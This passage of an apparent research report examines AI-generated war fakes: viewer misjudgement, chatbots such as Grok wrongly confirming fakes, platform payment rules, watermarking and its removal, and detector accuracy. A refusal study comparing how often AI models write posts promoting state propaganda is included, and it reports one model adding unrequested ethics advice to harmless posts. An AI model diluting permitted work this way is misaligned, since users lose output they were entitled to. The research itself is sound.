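Such mistakes are likely to be common even among people who are trying to be careful. Liang and colleagues' reviewers judged real crisis clips to be "generated" 22.8 percent of the time. Suppose viewers with the same accuracy saw 1,000 crisis clips, 100 of them AI-made. They would correctly identify about 60 fakes but also mistake about 205 real clips for fakes, so more than three-quarters of the clips they rejected would be genuine. The reviewers may have been unusually suspicious because they saw so many fakes, but the problem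 remains as long as real footage outnumbers AI footage.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines what happens when suspicion is widespread but AI fakes are still rare. It focuses on Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces since April 2023 and most false material consists of invented text and miscaptioned pictures. Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under posts on X and sorted them by whether the commenter trusted the post and why.

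In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1 percent expressed distrust and 9.4 percent trust. But only 10.3 percent of the reasons that distrustful commenters gave concerned AI, while 37 percent concerned distrust of the presenter. Some of these commenters apparently accepted the recording as genuine and defended what they thought al-Burhan had said. The distrustful commenters were rejecting the presenter or his politics, so a fake from a source they liked might well have fooled them.

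In the opposite case, the politician Mubarak Ardol said in July 2023 that an embarrassing leaked recording of him was AI-made, though it was authentic. Researchers call the advantage that politicians gain from such denials the liar's dividend, but Ardol gained very little. Among 105 comments, 91.4 percent rejected his claim and 1.9 percent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not have imitated the overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as voice models improve.

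Claims that footage was fake were much more successful when people wanted to believe them. Early in the war, the army's supporters spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that any video of him was AI-generated. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had heard it and then seen a video of Hemedti, 52.6 percent thought the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

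Mohamed acknowledges that comments are a poor substitute for an opinion poll. People who comment are more political than those who only watch, and X's algorithm influences who sees a post. Still, the Hemedti case shows that doubt can spread without many fakes. People only need to know that such fakes are possible, so removing most AI fakes from a platform may do little to restore trust in real footage.

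### Chatbots that confirmed fakes

Viewers who have doubts increasingly ask a chatbot. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether it is true. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined this practice during the June 2025 war, when one AI video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The study covered over 100,000 posts from the war's first three days, according to NPR (2025). Grok's answers were more consistent when it could draw on Community Notes, but it still contradicted itself.

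Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* found that in 2026 Grok gave wrong dates and places for footage, confused real clips with AI ones and answered differently depending on the language of the question. Grok also misidentified footage of a Glasgow fire as showing Tel Aviv and labelled a genuine photograph of the same fire AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

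Full Fact also tested chatbots more systematically. From February 2026, just before publishing each fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok and one Gemini model said that a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral was real. Grok, ChatGPT and another Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip of a fighter jet being shot down for footage of Israel's missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

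Some models gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its article, but Grok still identified the human chain as real. The test therefore covered the period when chatbots have the least information, which is also when viewers of a breaking story are most likely to ask them about it.

The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and the questions were harder than average because they all concerned claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said the developer channel differs from the normal ChatGPT and that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Both objections are fair, though Google ran its retest after the fact-checks were online. X did not respond.

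A chatbot that wrongly says a fake is real may do more harm than the fake alone, because it appears to confirm the footage to people who were unsure and careful enough to ask. No experiment has yet measured how much more likely this makes them to believe or share the fake.

### Harm per view from profit-seekers and states

No study has compared the harm per view of fakes made for money and fakes made for a state. Wack and colleagues tested only a state operation, and the recognition studies used clips that researchers had made.

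The same clip, with the same caption and from a similar-looking account, should affect a given viewer the same way whether the poster wants money or works for a ministry. Any difference in harm must come from what the two groups post, who sees it, when and how often.

States may have an advantage in choosing the audience and the moment. Few people saw PRISONBREAK's appeal to free the prisoners at Evin, but anyone who obeyed would have walked towards a building that had just been bombed. There is no evidence that anyone did. Russian officers' fake flag videos need to deceive only a few generals to do serious harm.

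States may also benefit from repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, the well-established finding that people rate a claim as truer after hearing it repeatedly. An operation can deliberately exploit this by repeating one message for months. But hundreds of unconnected accounts copying the same video of missiles over Tel Aviv also repeat a claim, and they may reach far more people.

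Some fakes made for money may do more harm than those made by states. The crypto scammers whom ZachXBT exposed took six figures from their victims, one of the few losses in this field that anyone has quantified. Creators seeking profit also have a reason to choose the most frightening scene available, whether or not it helps either side. Every exposed fake, whatever its maker's motive, makes real photographs easier to dismiss.

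Researchers could test part of this by showing random groups of people fakes whose makers are known and real clips of similar events, all with identical captions. They could also vary the number of repetitions and question the same people again a week later to see whether any change in belief lasted. They could not ethically send a false warning to people under bombardment, which may be the case that matters most, so evidence on that will have to come from interviews with people who received one.

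## Cutting off payment to creators

A platform can stop paying for war fakes without deleting a post or working out who is behind an account. X changed its payment rules several times in 2026. Each change was a chance to see how many fakes depend on the money, but X appears to have published no results. Evidence from outside X comes from a few counts made early in the war and from studies of earlier changes on other platforms.

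### The rule of 3 March

Bier announced the first change on the fourth day of the war. Anyone who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated would lose X's payments for 90 days, and permanently after another offence. The post could stay up. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), X had never required users to disclose any AI content and was still testing a switch for marking posts as AI-made.

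X identifies violations through Community Notes or through metadata and other traces left by AI generators. 404 Media (2026) points out that people can easily remove the watermarks that generators add. AFP's follow-up in The News cites research by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that more than 90 percent of Community Notes never appear publicly. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech told AFP that X was unlikely to catch most violations without also punishing innocent accounts.

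*Briefing*, an Indicator newsletter (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026), describes 11 posts from the war's first days with published notes about misleading or unlabelled AI media, and at least 38 more whose notes lacked the ratings to appear. The posts with published notes had 36 million views, and the others had 47 million. If X had penalised only posts with published notes, it would have caught 22 percent of these posts and 43 percent of their views. It would have caught a smaller share of all fakes, because every post in the sample had attracted at least one note writer. X may have published some of the missing notes later, which would raise these figures.

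The rule also leaves out much of the material that misleads people. It covers only videos, so it would not apply to the fake satellite image of the American base in Bahrain or the AI images of Khamenei's corpse in Mantzarlis's sample. It does not cover old footage or clips from computer games, although 404 Media notes that the same three clips from the game *Arma 3* circulated at the start of every new conflict for a decade. Creators can also still earn from a fake if they label it, even if it is as widely seen as the Tel Aviv missile video from the pro-Iran network BRICS4CLICKS.

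Accounts outside the payment programme lose no money when X cuts off payment. Mantzarlis found that all the accounts with published notes had a blue tick and concluded that they were eligible for pay, but a tick was only one of the conditions. Some may have had too few views or verified followers to qualify. One of these accounts belonged to the businessman Grant Cardone, who ignored Bier's request to label a fake video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. AFP reported that the post had more than two million views.

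Even creators who are in the programme face very different penalties. Posting a fake is worth the risk when

g > p × L

where g is the extra money the fake brings in, p is the chance that X catches it, and L is the pay that the creator would lose in 90 days. Robby Lefkowitz, the dating provocateur, reported earning at least $3,000 in a typical month, so 90 days without pay would cost an account like his about $9,000. A fake that brought in $800 would be a bad bet if the chance of detection exceeded 9 percent. An account that earns the $30 minimum every two weeks would lose only about $190. If a fake brought it $100, the gamble would pay unless X caught more than half of such posts.

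At the 22 percent detection rate in Mantzarlis's sample, the rule should deter established accounts but not small ones. It works better against people who post fakes repeatedly, because if each post had an independent 22 percent chance of detection, someone who posted ten would have a 92 percent chance of losing pay at least once. But an operator with a supply of hacked or purchased accounts can replace any that X penalises, which reduces L to the cost of another account.

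### Fakes in the weeks after the rule

In AFP's follow-up on 16 March, ISD's Joe Bodnar said that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war and that creators did not seem to have been deterred. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel, which had more views than Bier's announcement. AFP's fact-checkers were still finding fakes on accounts with paid badges. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments.

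ISD also found that BRICS4CLICKS's unlabelled AI videos had drawn millions of views, and saw this as a sign of inconsistent enforcement. But its data start on 28 February, three days before the rule, and ISD does not separate the views before the rule from those after it. X may also have stopped paying some of the accounts ISD was watching without ISD being able to tell, because a creator can lose pay without any visible change to the account.

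None of this shows that the rule failed. Suppose creators would have posted 10,000 unlabelled fakes in the second week of March without the rule and posted 6,000 with it. The rule would have prevented 4,000, but Bodnar's feeds would still have looked flooded. A fall in the number of fakes would be equally hard to interpret, because interest in the war might have fallen too. Judging the rule requires a count of fakes from before it took effect and a comparison with something it did not affect.

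Still images are one possible comparison, since the rule applies only to videos:

relative change = (videos after ÷ videos before) / (images after ÷ images before)

If unlabelled AI videos on X fell from 1,000 a day to 600 while AI images fell from 500 to 450, videos would be at 0.6 of their earlier level and images at 0.9. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives 0.67, which would suggest the rule had cut videos by about a third. This estimate would be too large if creators had switched from videos to images to avoid the penalty.

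Researchers could run a rough version of this test with X's public notes data by extending the CONVEX dataset, which already separates images from videos, beyond January 2026. Only three days of war preceded the rule, though, too few to establish a trend. Mantzarlis's count is the closest thing to a baseline because it used notes from before the announcement, but nobody appears to have repeated it.

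### The plan to pay less for foreign audiences

On 25 March Bier announced a change that would have affected a different group, creators with large audiences outside their own region. From the next day, X would give more weight to views from a creator's home region, including neighbouring countries and people who spoke the same language. Creators abroad could still comment on American politics, he said, but X "just won't send money overseas for that content."

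Musk paused the plan within hours. In *Elon Musk Halts X Plan to Prioritize Local Impressions*, Ahene attributes the reversal to criticism from creators outside the United States. Many post in English because few people in their own countries use X. They argued that the change would also penalise people who posted about sport, fashion or technology. Engadget reports that Bier advised one such user to post about daily life in Portugal.

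The criticism was fair, but the plan would have tested the profit motive better than the March rule did. It didn't depend on judging whether a video was fake, so creators could not avoid it by removing a watermark. Someone in Bangladesh making war videos for Americans would have earned less from every post, while someone in Texas making the same videos would have lost little. If the fakes were mainly a foreign business, fakes from accounts abroad should then have fallen faster than those from American accounts. The plan would have done nothing about Americans who shared the same fakes, and X might have misjudged where some creators lived.

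X also cut its payments for clickbait. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* notes that the underlying incentive remained because creators still needed sustained attention to qualify for pay.

### Original Content Rewards

X replaced its whole revenue-sharing programme with Original Content Rewards in September. Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, said the old programme's incentives had become "misaligned" because some people were reusing others' content to earn payouts (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*). X stopped accepting new members to the old programme on 7 August, and existing members could apply for the new one from 8 September. The first payment to those who transferred was due on 25 September (Chowdhury, 2026, *X ends creator revenue share program; Final payout coming in September*).

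X kept the March rule on unlabelled AI conflict videos and added broader exclusions. A post earns nothing if it contains disinformation or misleading content, has a helpful Community Note, or copies someone else's work. These conditions also apply to still images and miscaptioned footage, which the March rule did not cover. Accounts of political or government organisations cannot join the payment programme, nor can accounts whose pay X has paused for an earlier violation.

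X also changed the entry requirement. Creators once needed five million views of any kind in three months, but they now need 500,000 Home timeline views from verified users within 90 days, not counting replies. If Premium subscribers accounted for 0.8 percent of views, matching their share of X's users, an account would need about 62 million views to qualify. The actual number is probably lower because subscribers are likely to use X more. The new threshold should still exclude many small accounts, which the March rule does little to deter.

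The ban on copies matters most for war fakes. Under the old programme, reposting a viral clip made more sense than paying for a new one. Now the copier earns nothing if X recognises the copy, but someone who generates a new scene might still be paid. X's definition of original content covers anything a person has "written, filmed, designed, or produced", but X does not specify on the page whether a video made from a prompt qualifies. The definition excludes content created "using automated means", which could refer to AI generators or only to bots. If X treats prompted videos as original, the new programme could lead to fewer copies of each fake but more distinct fakes.

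Payment checks have also become a little stricter for U.S. creators. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators* that since 2 September they have had to collect their earnings through X's own payment service, which requires a verified phone number. Creators elsewhere still use Stripe, which checks their identity. These checks could help X notice when one person collects money for thirty accounts, but they don't cover accounts that never ask for payment.

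On 1 November, X added another incentive to post videos by offering cash bonuses to invited users (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). Because the program is invitation-only, X can choose whom it pays, but the bonuses also encourage creators to use the format in which AI war fakes have spread most visibly.

No one has published data showing whether fakes became rarer after September. The new threshold would allow a much better study than the March rule did, because researchers with X's data could compare accounts just above and just below 500,000 qualifying views. The two groups should be similar except in whether they can be paid.

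### Effects of pay on what people post

Economists have already used this method on YouTube. In February 2018, after advertisers boycotted the site over extremist content, YouTube began requiring members of its partner programme to have at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) studied 484 German channels with 900 to 1,200 subscribers. Channels just below and just above the subscriber threshold had behaved alike before the change, so the paper attributed later differences to losing access to the programme.

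Creators who lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month over the next six months than those who kept it. The whole sample averaged 3.2, but four-fifths of the channels had lost access, which lowered the average. If the gap were the same throughout the sample, channels that lost access would have uploaded about 2.7 videos a month and the others about 5.5, so losing access would have cut output roughly in half. The sample is small and leaves out the roughly 46 percent of the original channels that had quit YouTube by late 2020.

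The fall is surprising because, according to YouTube, 99 percent of the affected channels had made less than $100 in the previous year. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think that creators also cared about the status of being a YouTube partner. Someone who runs twenty anonymous war accounts probably cares less about that status, so cutting off payment could have a smaller effect on fakes.

After losing pay, channels that made only mainstream content cut their uploads significantly, while channels with some niche videos did not. This fits the expectation that losing pay would discourage profit-seekers more than partisans, since a creator who switches from celebrity gossip to missile strikes resembles the mainstream group more than a volunteer with one cause does. But the researchers found no clear reduction among newer channels, and many war accounts are new.

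An experiment on sharing news suggests that penalties weaken the effect of rewards but don't eliminate it. Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi (2023), in *Tokenization of social media engagements*, asked 1,501 Americans whether they would share headlines about COVID-19, some of them false. Some participants first read about an imaginary system that would pay them in digital tokens for the engagement their posts received. This offer raised willingness to share false headlines by about nine percentage points. When the system also took tokens away for misinformation or hate speech, the increase was about four points.

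The smaller increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed people who failed a check of whether they understood the scenario. The payments were hypothetical, and willingness to share true, neutral headlines rose even more. People who expect pay for attention may post more of everything. Consistent with this, *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* found that videos longer than a minute became more than twice as common once TikTok paid for them, but conspiracy theories did not.

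Platforms could also pay people to correct fakes. X's payment rule depends partly on volunteers who write notes, but more notes would help only if enough raters agreed on them. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compared the 90 days after Weibo, a Chinese social network, introduced such payments with a forecast of what would have happened without them. People wrote more corrections than forecast, especially at first, but the quality of the corrections almost exactly matched the forecast, and there was no clear evidence that Weibo displayed more of them over the whole period. Engagement per correction fell below the forecast.

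### Other platforms' payment rules

Other platforms exclude different things from pay, and their rules would catch different fakes.

| Platform | What it pays for | Exclusion most relevant to war fakes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Original posts that Premium users see | Unlabelled AI conflict videos; misleading or copied posts | Labelled fakes |
| TikTok | Videos longer than a minute | Short clips | Longer fakes; sale of accounts |
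| Facebook | Ads and bonuses on popular posts | Content that fact-checkers rate false | Few checks; none in the US |
| YouTube | A share of advertising revenue | Mass-produced or repetitive videos | A single convincing fake |
| Medium, Pixiv, Reddit | Varies | All AI-generated content | Old footage with a false caption |

TikTok's length requirement excludes short fakes from payment only by accident. YouTube's policy against paying for "inauthentic content", as it has called it since July 2025, seems better suited to the AI-narrated channels that DFRLab found, because it does not depend on whether their stories are true.

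*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit ban earnings from AI-generated material, partly because they consider it low in quality and originality. Their moderators therefore don't have to decide what happened in Tel Aviv, but the bans also stop people who use AI honestly from earning money. Of the three, only Medium gives users a form for reporting violations, and it does not allow appeals. X's narrower rule doesn't penalise openly AI-made cartoons, but X has to distinguish real war footage from fake to enforce it.

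Meta's rules are stricter on paper than in practice. Under the rules, content rated false by a partner fact-checker cannot earn money, and accounts that repeatedly post such content can lose access to pay. What To Fix, a non-profit that studies how platforms pay people, tested these rules with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checker in Meta's programme. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025.

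Of these pages, 51 had been in at least one of Meta's payment programmes. Meta invited nine of them to its newest programme, including the page with the most fact-checks, 464. Some pages received as many as 30 "false" ratings before losing pay. Of the pages that lost pay, 84 percent later regained it. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted only two days. In several cases, Meta restored payments although Raskrinkavanje had not withdrawn its ratings.

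These percentages cover at most 51 pages, and Meta may enforce its rules differently outside Bosnia. Meta did not respond to What To Fix's questions. Even so, the study shows why the length of a ban matters, since an account that earns $1,500 a month loses $4,500 in a 90-day ban but only $100 in a two-day ban. In 2025 Meta also replaced its American fact-checking partnerships with community notes, which carry no penalties, so it is unclear how it now identifies false content in the United States when deciding whom to pay.

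Stricter enforcement would also hurt some honest people. Most payment decisions are automatic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Content*, and creators and independent media can lose their income overnight when a platform makes a mistake. Reporters who film real explosions are especially at risk because viewers often mistake genuine crisis footage for AI, and an incorrect Community Note could cost them three months of platform pay.

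### Money from outside the platforms

A creator who loses platform pay may have other income. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) found that channels with problematic content used outside sources of income in more of their videos than randomly chosen channels did. The study could not establish why, but such income makes losing YouTube's advertising revenue less of a threat.

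Websites can earn from advertising networks instead. Silverman and Mantzarlis cite a report by the advertising technology company DoubleVerify on more than 200 AI-written sites that posed as lifestyle blogs and took revenue from legitimate publishers. The sites did not cover the war, but the same method would work for war news. Advertising companies can cut off such a site without proving that any article is false, because the fake audience or duplicated pages already break their rules. When one owner runs 200 sites, it makes sense to block the owner's payment account as well as each site.

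Cryptocurrency donations and scams are harder to stop. Explosive Media asks its audience for crypto, and the donors presumably chose to support it. A company that issues a digital coin may be able to freeze it, and an exchange can refuse to convert it into ordinary money, but neither has an obvious reason to block a legal donation. Exchanges and police do have grounds to act against fraud, such as the scams ZachXBT exposed, whether or not the scammers' war posts were true.

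Governments can pay influencers directly. In September 2024, American prosecutors alleged that two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had secretly put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that paid American commentators to make videos. That is more than 300 times the highest estimate of what BRICS4CLICKS could have earned from X in the war's first month. Losing X's payments would hardly matter to someone with a contract of that size.

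Sanctions are the most direct financial measure against states, because they apply whether or not a post is false. They can affect both a platform's sale of subscriptions to listed people or organisations and its payments to them. According to The News, the Tech Transparency Project reported before the war that X was apparently making money from at least 25 paid accounts held by Iranian officials and state media, which may have breached US sanctions. X then removed the badges from some of the accounts.

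Meta faces similar accusations over payments. What To Fix's *Monetizing Sanctioned Pages* describes pages that stayed eligible to share revenue despite links to sanctioned state bodies, military units and individuals. Meta could face administrative or criminal penalties if regulators found that it had broken EU sanctions law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Accounts linked to EU-sanctioned pro-Russian influence actors*. Eligibility does not prove that Meta paid anyone, and the summary refers only to possible earnings.

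Removing a paid badge could reduce an account's reach and authority. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that verification is still an input to the model that ranks posts, although X's published code does not show how much it matters. A creator who loses pay under the March rule can keep the badge and whatever advantage it brings. Sanctions can also remove a badge, but only if authorities have identified and listed the account's owner. They would not have exposed the Revolutionary Guard's fake Scottish accounts, whose operators did not use their real names.

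### Effects on each kind of actor

Established creators who depend on X's payments have the strongest reason to stop posting unlabelled fakes. The YouTube study suggests that some would post much less after losing pay, and X's threshold now makes it harder for small accounts to qualify for payment. People who copy clips have had less to gain since September, provided X enforces its originality rule. Anyone who sells prompts, accounts or fraudulent tokens still has reason to pay people who make new fakes.

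Profit-seekers can also move to another platform. They can post the same minute-long video on X and TikTok at no extra cost. At the rates Graham and Everything-PR estimate, someone with a million eligible views on each would lose only about 1 to 3 percent of their income if X stopped paying. No study has measured how many creators moved after March, but 72 percent of the views in the pro-Iran campaign that Cyabra described were already on TikTok. Moving would be less attractive if platforms coordinated to exclude the same creators, and a shared list of payout accounts that had earned from fakes would help more than a list of usernames.

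Cutting off payment has little direct effect on state operations. X's payout list excludes Iran and Russia, and X now bars government accounts from its rewards, but neither country needs a few hundred dollars to keep posting. Outlets such as the *Tehran Times* could still find fewer commercial clips to borrow if TikTok's payment rules made those clips less profitable. Contractors who work for a state and also collect platform pay would lose only the platform pay.

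Partisan volunteers lose nothing when platforms cut off payment, because platforms never paid them. Some may gain attention if commercial accounts post fewer fakes about the same events. Cutting pay is still worth doing because it removes a subsidy for deception, costs platforms little, and leaves people free to speak, but this case doesn't rest on any measured fall in the number of war fakes.

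## Measures by the companies that make AI generators

Platforms can act on a fake only after someone has posted it, but AI companies can act earlier by refusing the request, marking the output, banning the user or withdrawing a feature that people misuse. These measures don't affect reused real footage, which makes up about three-quarters of the misleading videos in CONVEX, the Community Notes dataset.

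### From prompt to post

The maker of the altered satellite image of the American base in Bahrain used a Google AI tool to add heavy damage to a genuine picture from February 2025. Google could have refused the request, but the tool carried it out and hid a SynthID watermark in the result.

BBC Verify found that watermark with Google's detector. It also noticed that three vehicles outside the base were in exactly the same spots in both pictures, which were supposedly taken a year apart. The vehicles mattered because the watermark shows only that someone generated or edited the file with a Google tool, so a real photograph retouched with that tool could carry it too. Iran had in fact struck the base, but the watermark could not show whether it had.

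The watermark was in the file from the start, but no platform appears to have acted on it before the picture spread. Google could also have searched its records for the account that made the image and banned the user. It has not said publicly whether it did.

### How the marks work

Companies mark AI output in two main ways. The first is signed metadata, which the industry calls Content Credentials and which follows the C2PA standard. When a tool makes a picture, it records how it made the picture, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs the record and the code with a key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public certificate, and the check fails if someone has altered the record or the picture.

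Signed metadata can hold a lot of detail and is hard to forge, but it is stored alongside the picture and can be lost when a website or app saves a new copy. The second method, an invisible watermark, puts the signal into the picture itself.

A simple older scheme shows how a change too small to see can still be easy for software to find. The tool makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by plus or minus one, according to the pattern, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses roughly cancel. In a marked one, every pixel adds a little in the same direction, so the total stands out from chance by about

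z = ε√n / σ

standard deviations, where ε is the average change per pixel, n is the number of pixels and σ is how much brightness varies across the picture. With a million pixels, a change of half a level on a 255-level scale and a variation of 50 levels, z is 0.5 × 1,000 / 50 = 10. A score that high practically never happens by chance.

SynthID uses trained neural networks, rather than a fixed pattern, to spread a faint signal across the whole file. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that a matching detector should still recover the signal after cropping or compression. In audio, SynthID puts the signal in the sound's frequencies.

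*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested a version of SynthID for outside partners. It detected 99.72 percent of marked images even after the most damaging alterations in the test, and wrongly flagged one unmarked image in a thousand. The next best method detected 83.37 percent. These are the company's own results, and they do not cover the public detector.

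Heavy editing and compression still weaken a watermark, and EBU Spotlight warns that people are working on ways to get around SynthID. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 security study that stripped watermarks from AI images. Failing to find a mark is therefore not evidence that a picture is real. OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its checking tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

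### Which tools carry marks and who reads them

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024 and later to videos from Sora, which also carried a visible watermark. It added SynthID to images only in May 2026 and to audio in July. During the first month of the Iran war, an OpenAI image that had lost that metadata had no hidden watermark to identify it as AI-generated. OpenAI's announcements do not mention SynthID for Sora videos.

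On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to anyone who signs in. It recognises images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models will follow "soon". The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs is also a partner, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. The detector does not cover ByteDance, which makes Seedance, or xAI, which makes Grok, though both tools were on BBC Verify's list of popular tools for making war fakes.

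Platforms read some of these marks. Wu and colleagues report that in May 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling undisclosed synthetic videos that it detects, and that Meta uses provenance metadata in deciding which advertisements to label. X relies partly on metadata to enforce its payment rule. These measures fall short of checking every upload for every known mark, which the available tools would make difficult. Google bans bulk checking on its public detector. It offers businesses a separate detection service, but InfoQ (2026) lists only image formats for it, and the most widely seen fakes of the war were videos. In July, OpenAI opened its checker to other companies' software, for images and audio.

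Some fakes can be identified without a detector because they carry the AI generator's visible mark. PolitiFact found pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran with the Gemini logo still in the corner. Full Fact noted in *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* that a video said to show an Iranian attack on an American airbase in Qatar carried Sora's visible watermark. People shared both as real. Visible marks help fact-checkers, but they don't stop people who haven't noticed them or don't care from sharing the fakes.

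### Refusing the request

Companies would not need to mark AI fakes if their models reliably refused to make them. The best test of such refusals covers text. Quelle and colleagues drew claims from their collection of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state material, left out those that an automated fact-check had rated true, and asked 17 AI models to write social media posts supporting the rest. Their four prompts ranged from a plain request to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner, and none mentioned propaganda. Another model judged whether each answer promoted the claim at its original strength or made it worse. As a control, the researchers made the same requests for 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

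| Model | Promoted state-linked claims | Promoted harmless facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% |

Haiku was cautious even with harmless posts, adding unrequested advice on journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as watering them down. GPT-5.6 Sol toned down 35 percent of state claims and never made one more extreme, whereas the Ministral models invented extra details in more than 60 percent of their answers. Censorship can also lower scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted 96 percent of the harmless facts but only 18 percent of well-documented claims critical of China.

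An influence operation needs only one compliant model, so the most permissive provider matters more than the average one. The researchers tested only in English and expect models to comply more often in other languages.

Deciding which requests to block is harder for image and video generators than for text models. A text model can check a claim against the information it has, but a picture of Tel Aviv on fire is not false until someone posts it as news. A film-maker, a game designer and a fraudster could all type the same prompt. If ten of every 1,000 requests for war scenes were meant to deceive, a filter that blocked nine of those and 10 percent of the rest would reject 99 honest requests to stop nine deceptive ones. That may be justified for a realistic scene of a named city under attack this week, but much less so for war scenes in general.

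Nobody appears to have published a test of how often these generators refuse to make realistic scenes of current wars. The fakes of captured soldiers and the Qatar airbase show that Google's and OpenAI's tools have produced such scenes, but not how many requests the companies blocked. The crisis-video experiment by Liang and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on refusals. Nine generators continuing 1,830 real clips could have produced 16,470 videos, and the researchers obtained 16,056. If every generator received every clip, refusals and failures together were at most about 2.5 percent, unless the researchers had already dropped clips that the generators would not process. The clips also included disasters and other events, so the rate for war footage could be higher.

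Wu and colleagues recommend that providers closely check requests for crisis scenes and publish which kinds of request they have tested, with totals. Those totals would show whether viral AI fakes of war come mainly from profit-seeking creators or from states.

### Detectors for unmarked fakes

Where a fake carries no readable mark, the remaining technical option is software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models that can interpret images, using about 21,700 images from X. Half were AI-generated and half were real pictures with false captions. All six systems caught a smaller share of AI images over time. The researchers reported the following results for four of them.

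| System | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images wrongly flagged, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False alarms stayed roughly level, so the decline came from missed fakes. The detectors probably learned the flaws of older generators, which newer ones no longer produce. Gemma's result may be inflated, because the researchers had used a version of Gemma to sort the images into real and AI-generated. The test used only still images, so results for video could differ.

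These error rates would make detectors almost useless for scanning a war feed. Among 1,000 images of which 100 are AI-made, RINE at its late-2025 rate would catch 39 fakes and wrongly flag 275 real pictures, so only one flagged image in eight would be a fake. At Google's reported accuracy, a watermark check would wrongly flag about one real picture. If only half the fakes carried a watermark, the check would miss the other 50, but its positive results would still be reliable. A detector can help an investigator who has other evidence, but a platform that penalised people based on its results alone would mostly punish those who had posted real pictures.

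Chatbots are not a reliable substitute for watermarks. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three leading chatbots on Sora videos without watermarks, and the chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-made in 78 to 95 percent of prompts. One of the three was ChatGPT, which is made by OpenAI, the company that made Sora.

### Withdrawing a feature or banning a user

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place, press a button and describe what they wanted to see there. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) suggested reconstructing Pompeii or planning a lakeside cabin. The online researcher Henk van Ess used the generator to add a nuclear reactor that does not exist (Combs, 2026, *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*).

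AFP journalists tested the tool the next day and got fake satellite views of an Iranian nuclear site, a Russian bomb crater, a blast in Paris and a Syrian training ground for Islamic State fighters, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies war footage, said people were already using it to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools.

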